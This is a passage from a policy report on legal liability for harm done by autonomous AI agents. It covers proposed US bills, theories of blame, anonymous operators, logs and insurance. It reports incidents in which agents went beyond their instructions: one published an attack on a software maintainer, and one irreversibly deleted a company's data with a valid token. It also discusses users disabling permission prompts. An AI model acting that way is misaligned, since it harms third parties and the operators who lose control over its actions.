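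Congress is considering two proposals that go beyond existing law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report). Current hacking law generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that this is a poor fit for an agent that nobody told to break in. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate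 liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The bill would probably not have helped in either 2026 incident. MJ Rathbun published its attack through its own account and didn't break into anything. The PocketOS agent used a valid token for PocketOS's own storage, and the company would have been both the operator and the victim.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act in early October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is closer to the EU's strict liability than the Hawley-Murphy bill is.

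The table gives the likely effect of each law or policy when a user has disabled a safeguard and the agent then causes harm.

| Law or policy | User who disabled the safeguard | Developer who made that easy |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy but can blame the product's design | Can't blame the AI's autonomy but can blame the user's choice |
| FTC enforcement | A business remains responsible to its customers; a private user is mostly outside the FTC's remit | At risk mainly if it misled users about the safeguard |
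| Hawley-Murphy bill | The choice could help prove recklessness if the safeguard was meant to prevent hacking | Would have to defend the switch as compatible with reasonable measures |
| Trahan's draft | Could still face a negligence claim from the victim | Could have to compensate third parties despite having taken care |
| White House preference for lawsuits | The result depends on state law and the share of fault | The result depends on state law and the terms of the contract |

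Trahan's approach gives developers the strongest reason to remove bypass modes or limit them to containers. That would protect strangers but also take away a choice that many users make safely. A law could preserve some of that choice by letting the developer recover part of the compensation from a user who knowingly turned off a clearly explained safeguard.

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Rossini (2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

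### Instruction, control or prevention

These laws and proposals reflect different ideas about whom to blame. Under Ferguson's comparison with a tool, whoever gave the instruction is responsible. That works well when an agent does what it was told, but badly when it goes beyond its instructions, as both of these agents apparently did. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to fix software, and Crane had given his agent a routine task in a test environment.

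Markus Brinsa, a consultant, puts more weight on control. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) expects blame to fall on whoever wrote an agent's instructions, gave it its powers and held the records of what it did. In the matplotlib case, that standard points clearly to the operator, who gave the agent its accounts, told it not to ask and held the records. Control was divided in the PocketOS case. PocketOS held the token, Cursor ran the agent, and Railway decided what the token could do and whether a deletion was final.

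Crane bases responsibility on the ability to prevent harm. He wants services such as Railway to enforce limits themselves, with confirmations that an agent can't complete and tokens restricted to particular operations, because a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a general version of this idea in 1970: the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. At PocketOS that was probably Railway, which could have made the deletion reversible by delaying it, whatever the agent or its user did. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but Railway's later changes support this part of his case.

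| Basis for blame | Named proponent | Matplotlib attack | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ferguson | The operator, although no order to attack is known | PocketOS, although it hadn't asked for a deletion |
| Control | Brinsa | The operator | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway |
| Ability to prevent harm | Crane and Calabresi | The operator, by reading posts before publication | Railway, by delaying deletions |

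The best way to divide a loss among companies is by who could have prevented it, because a court can compare what each precaution would have cost. This approach is hard on a stranger like Shambaugh, who would need to know how the model, OpenClaw and the operator's settings had worked together. It would be fairer to let the victim claim first from the person who controlled the agent, who could then recover a share from any developer who had left out a cheap safeguard.

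Assigning losses based on who could have prevented the harm also makes sense when a user disables permission prompts. The user could have prevented the harm by leaving them on, so the user should usually bear most of the loss. But if the developer could have kept a final check on catastrophic commands with almost no burden on anyone, the developer should bear part of the loss.

### Unknown operators, missing logs and insurance

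A victim can't hold an operator liable without identifying them. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Shambaugh says it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is running on. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand account details from companies such as GitHub. But many courts first require evidence of a valid claim, to protect anonymous speech, and the details may be false. Many states, including California, also allow only a year to sue for defamation. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, along with operator liability and duties for platforms to enforce the rules. Harmless hobbyists would lose their anonymity too.

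Even a known operator may have no useful records. Apart from the agent's activity on GitHub, Shambaugh has only the operator's account of what happened, and the published personality file could be incomplete or invented. An owner who controls the machine can usually delete its logs. Someone who expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence. If they lose electronic records, a federal court can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable, but only if the person intended to keep them from the other side. It is harder to penalise an owner for logs that the agent's software routinely deleted before anyone complained.

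Ferguson said "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need records of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. These records would also show when a user turned off a safeguard, so they can help the developer as much as the victim. Private users face no similar pressure to keep such records.

A victim who wins may still not get paid. Standard American business liability policies exclude most losses of electronic data, so a company like PocketOS needs separate cyber or professional cover. The standard business policies usually cover defamation, but since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. Home insurance often doesn't cover defamation unless the owner has bought an extension, so a hobbyist in the matplotlib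 operator's position could have to pay any damages personally.

Insurers that continue to cover agents may set conditions, such as logs kept on a separate system or permission prompts for payments and deletions. If an employee then turned on bypass mode, the company could lose its insurance cover as well as its data.
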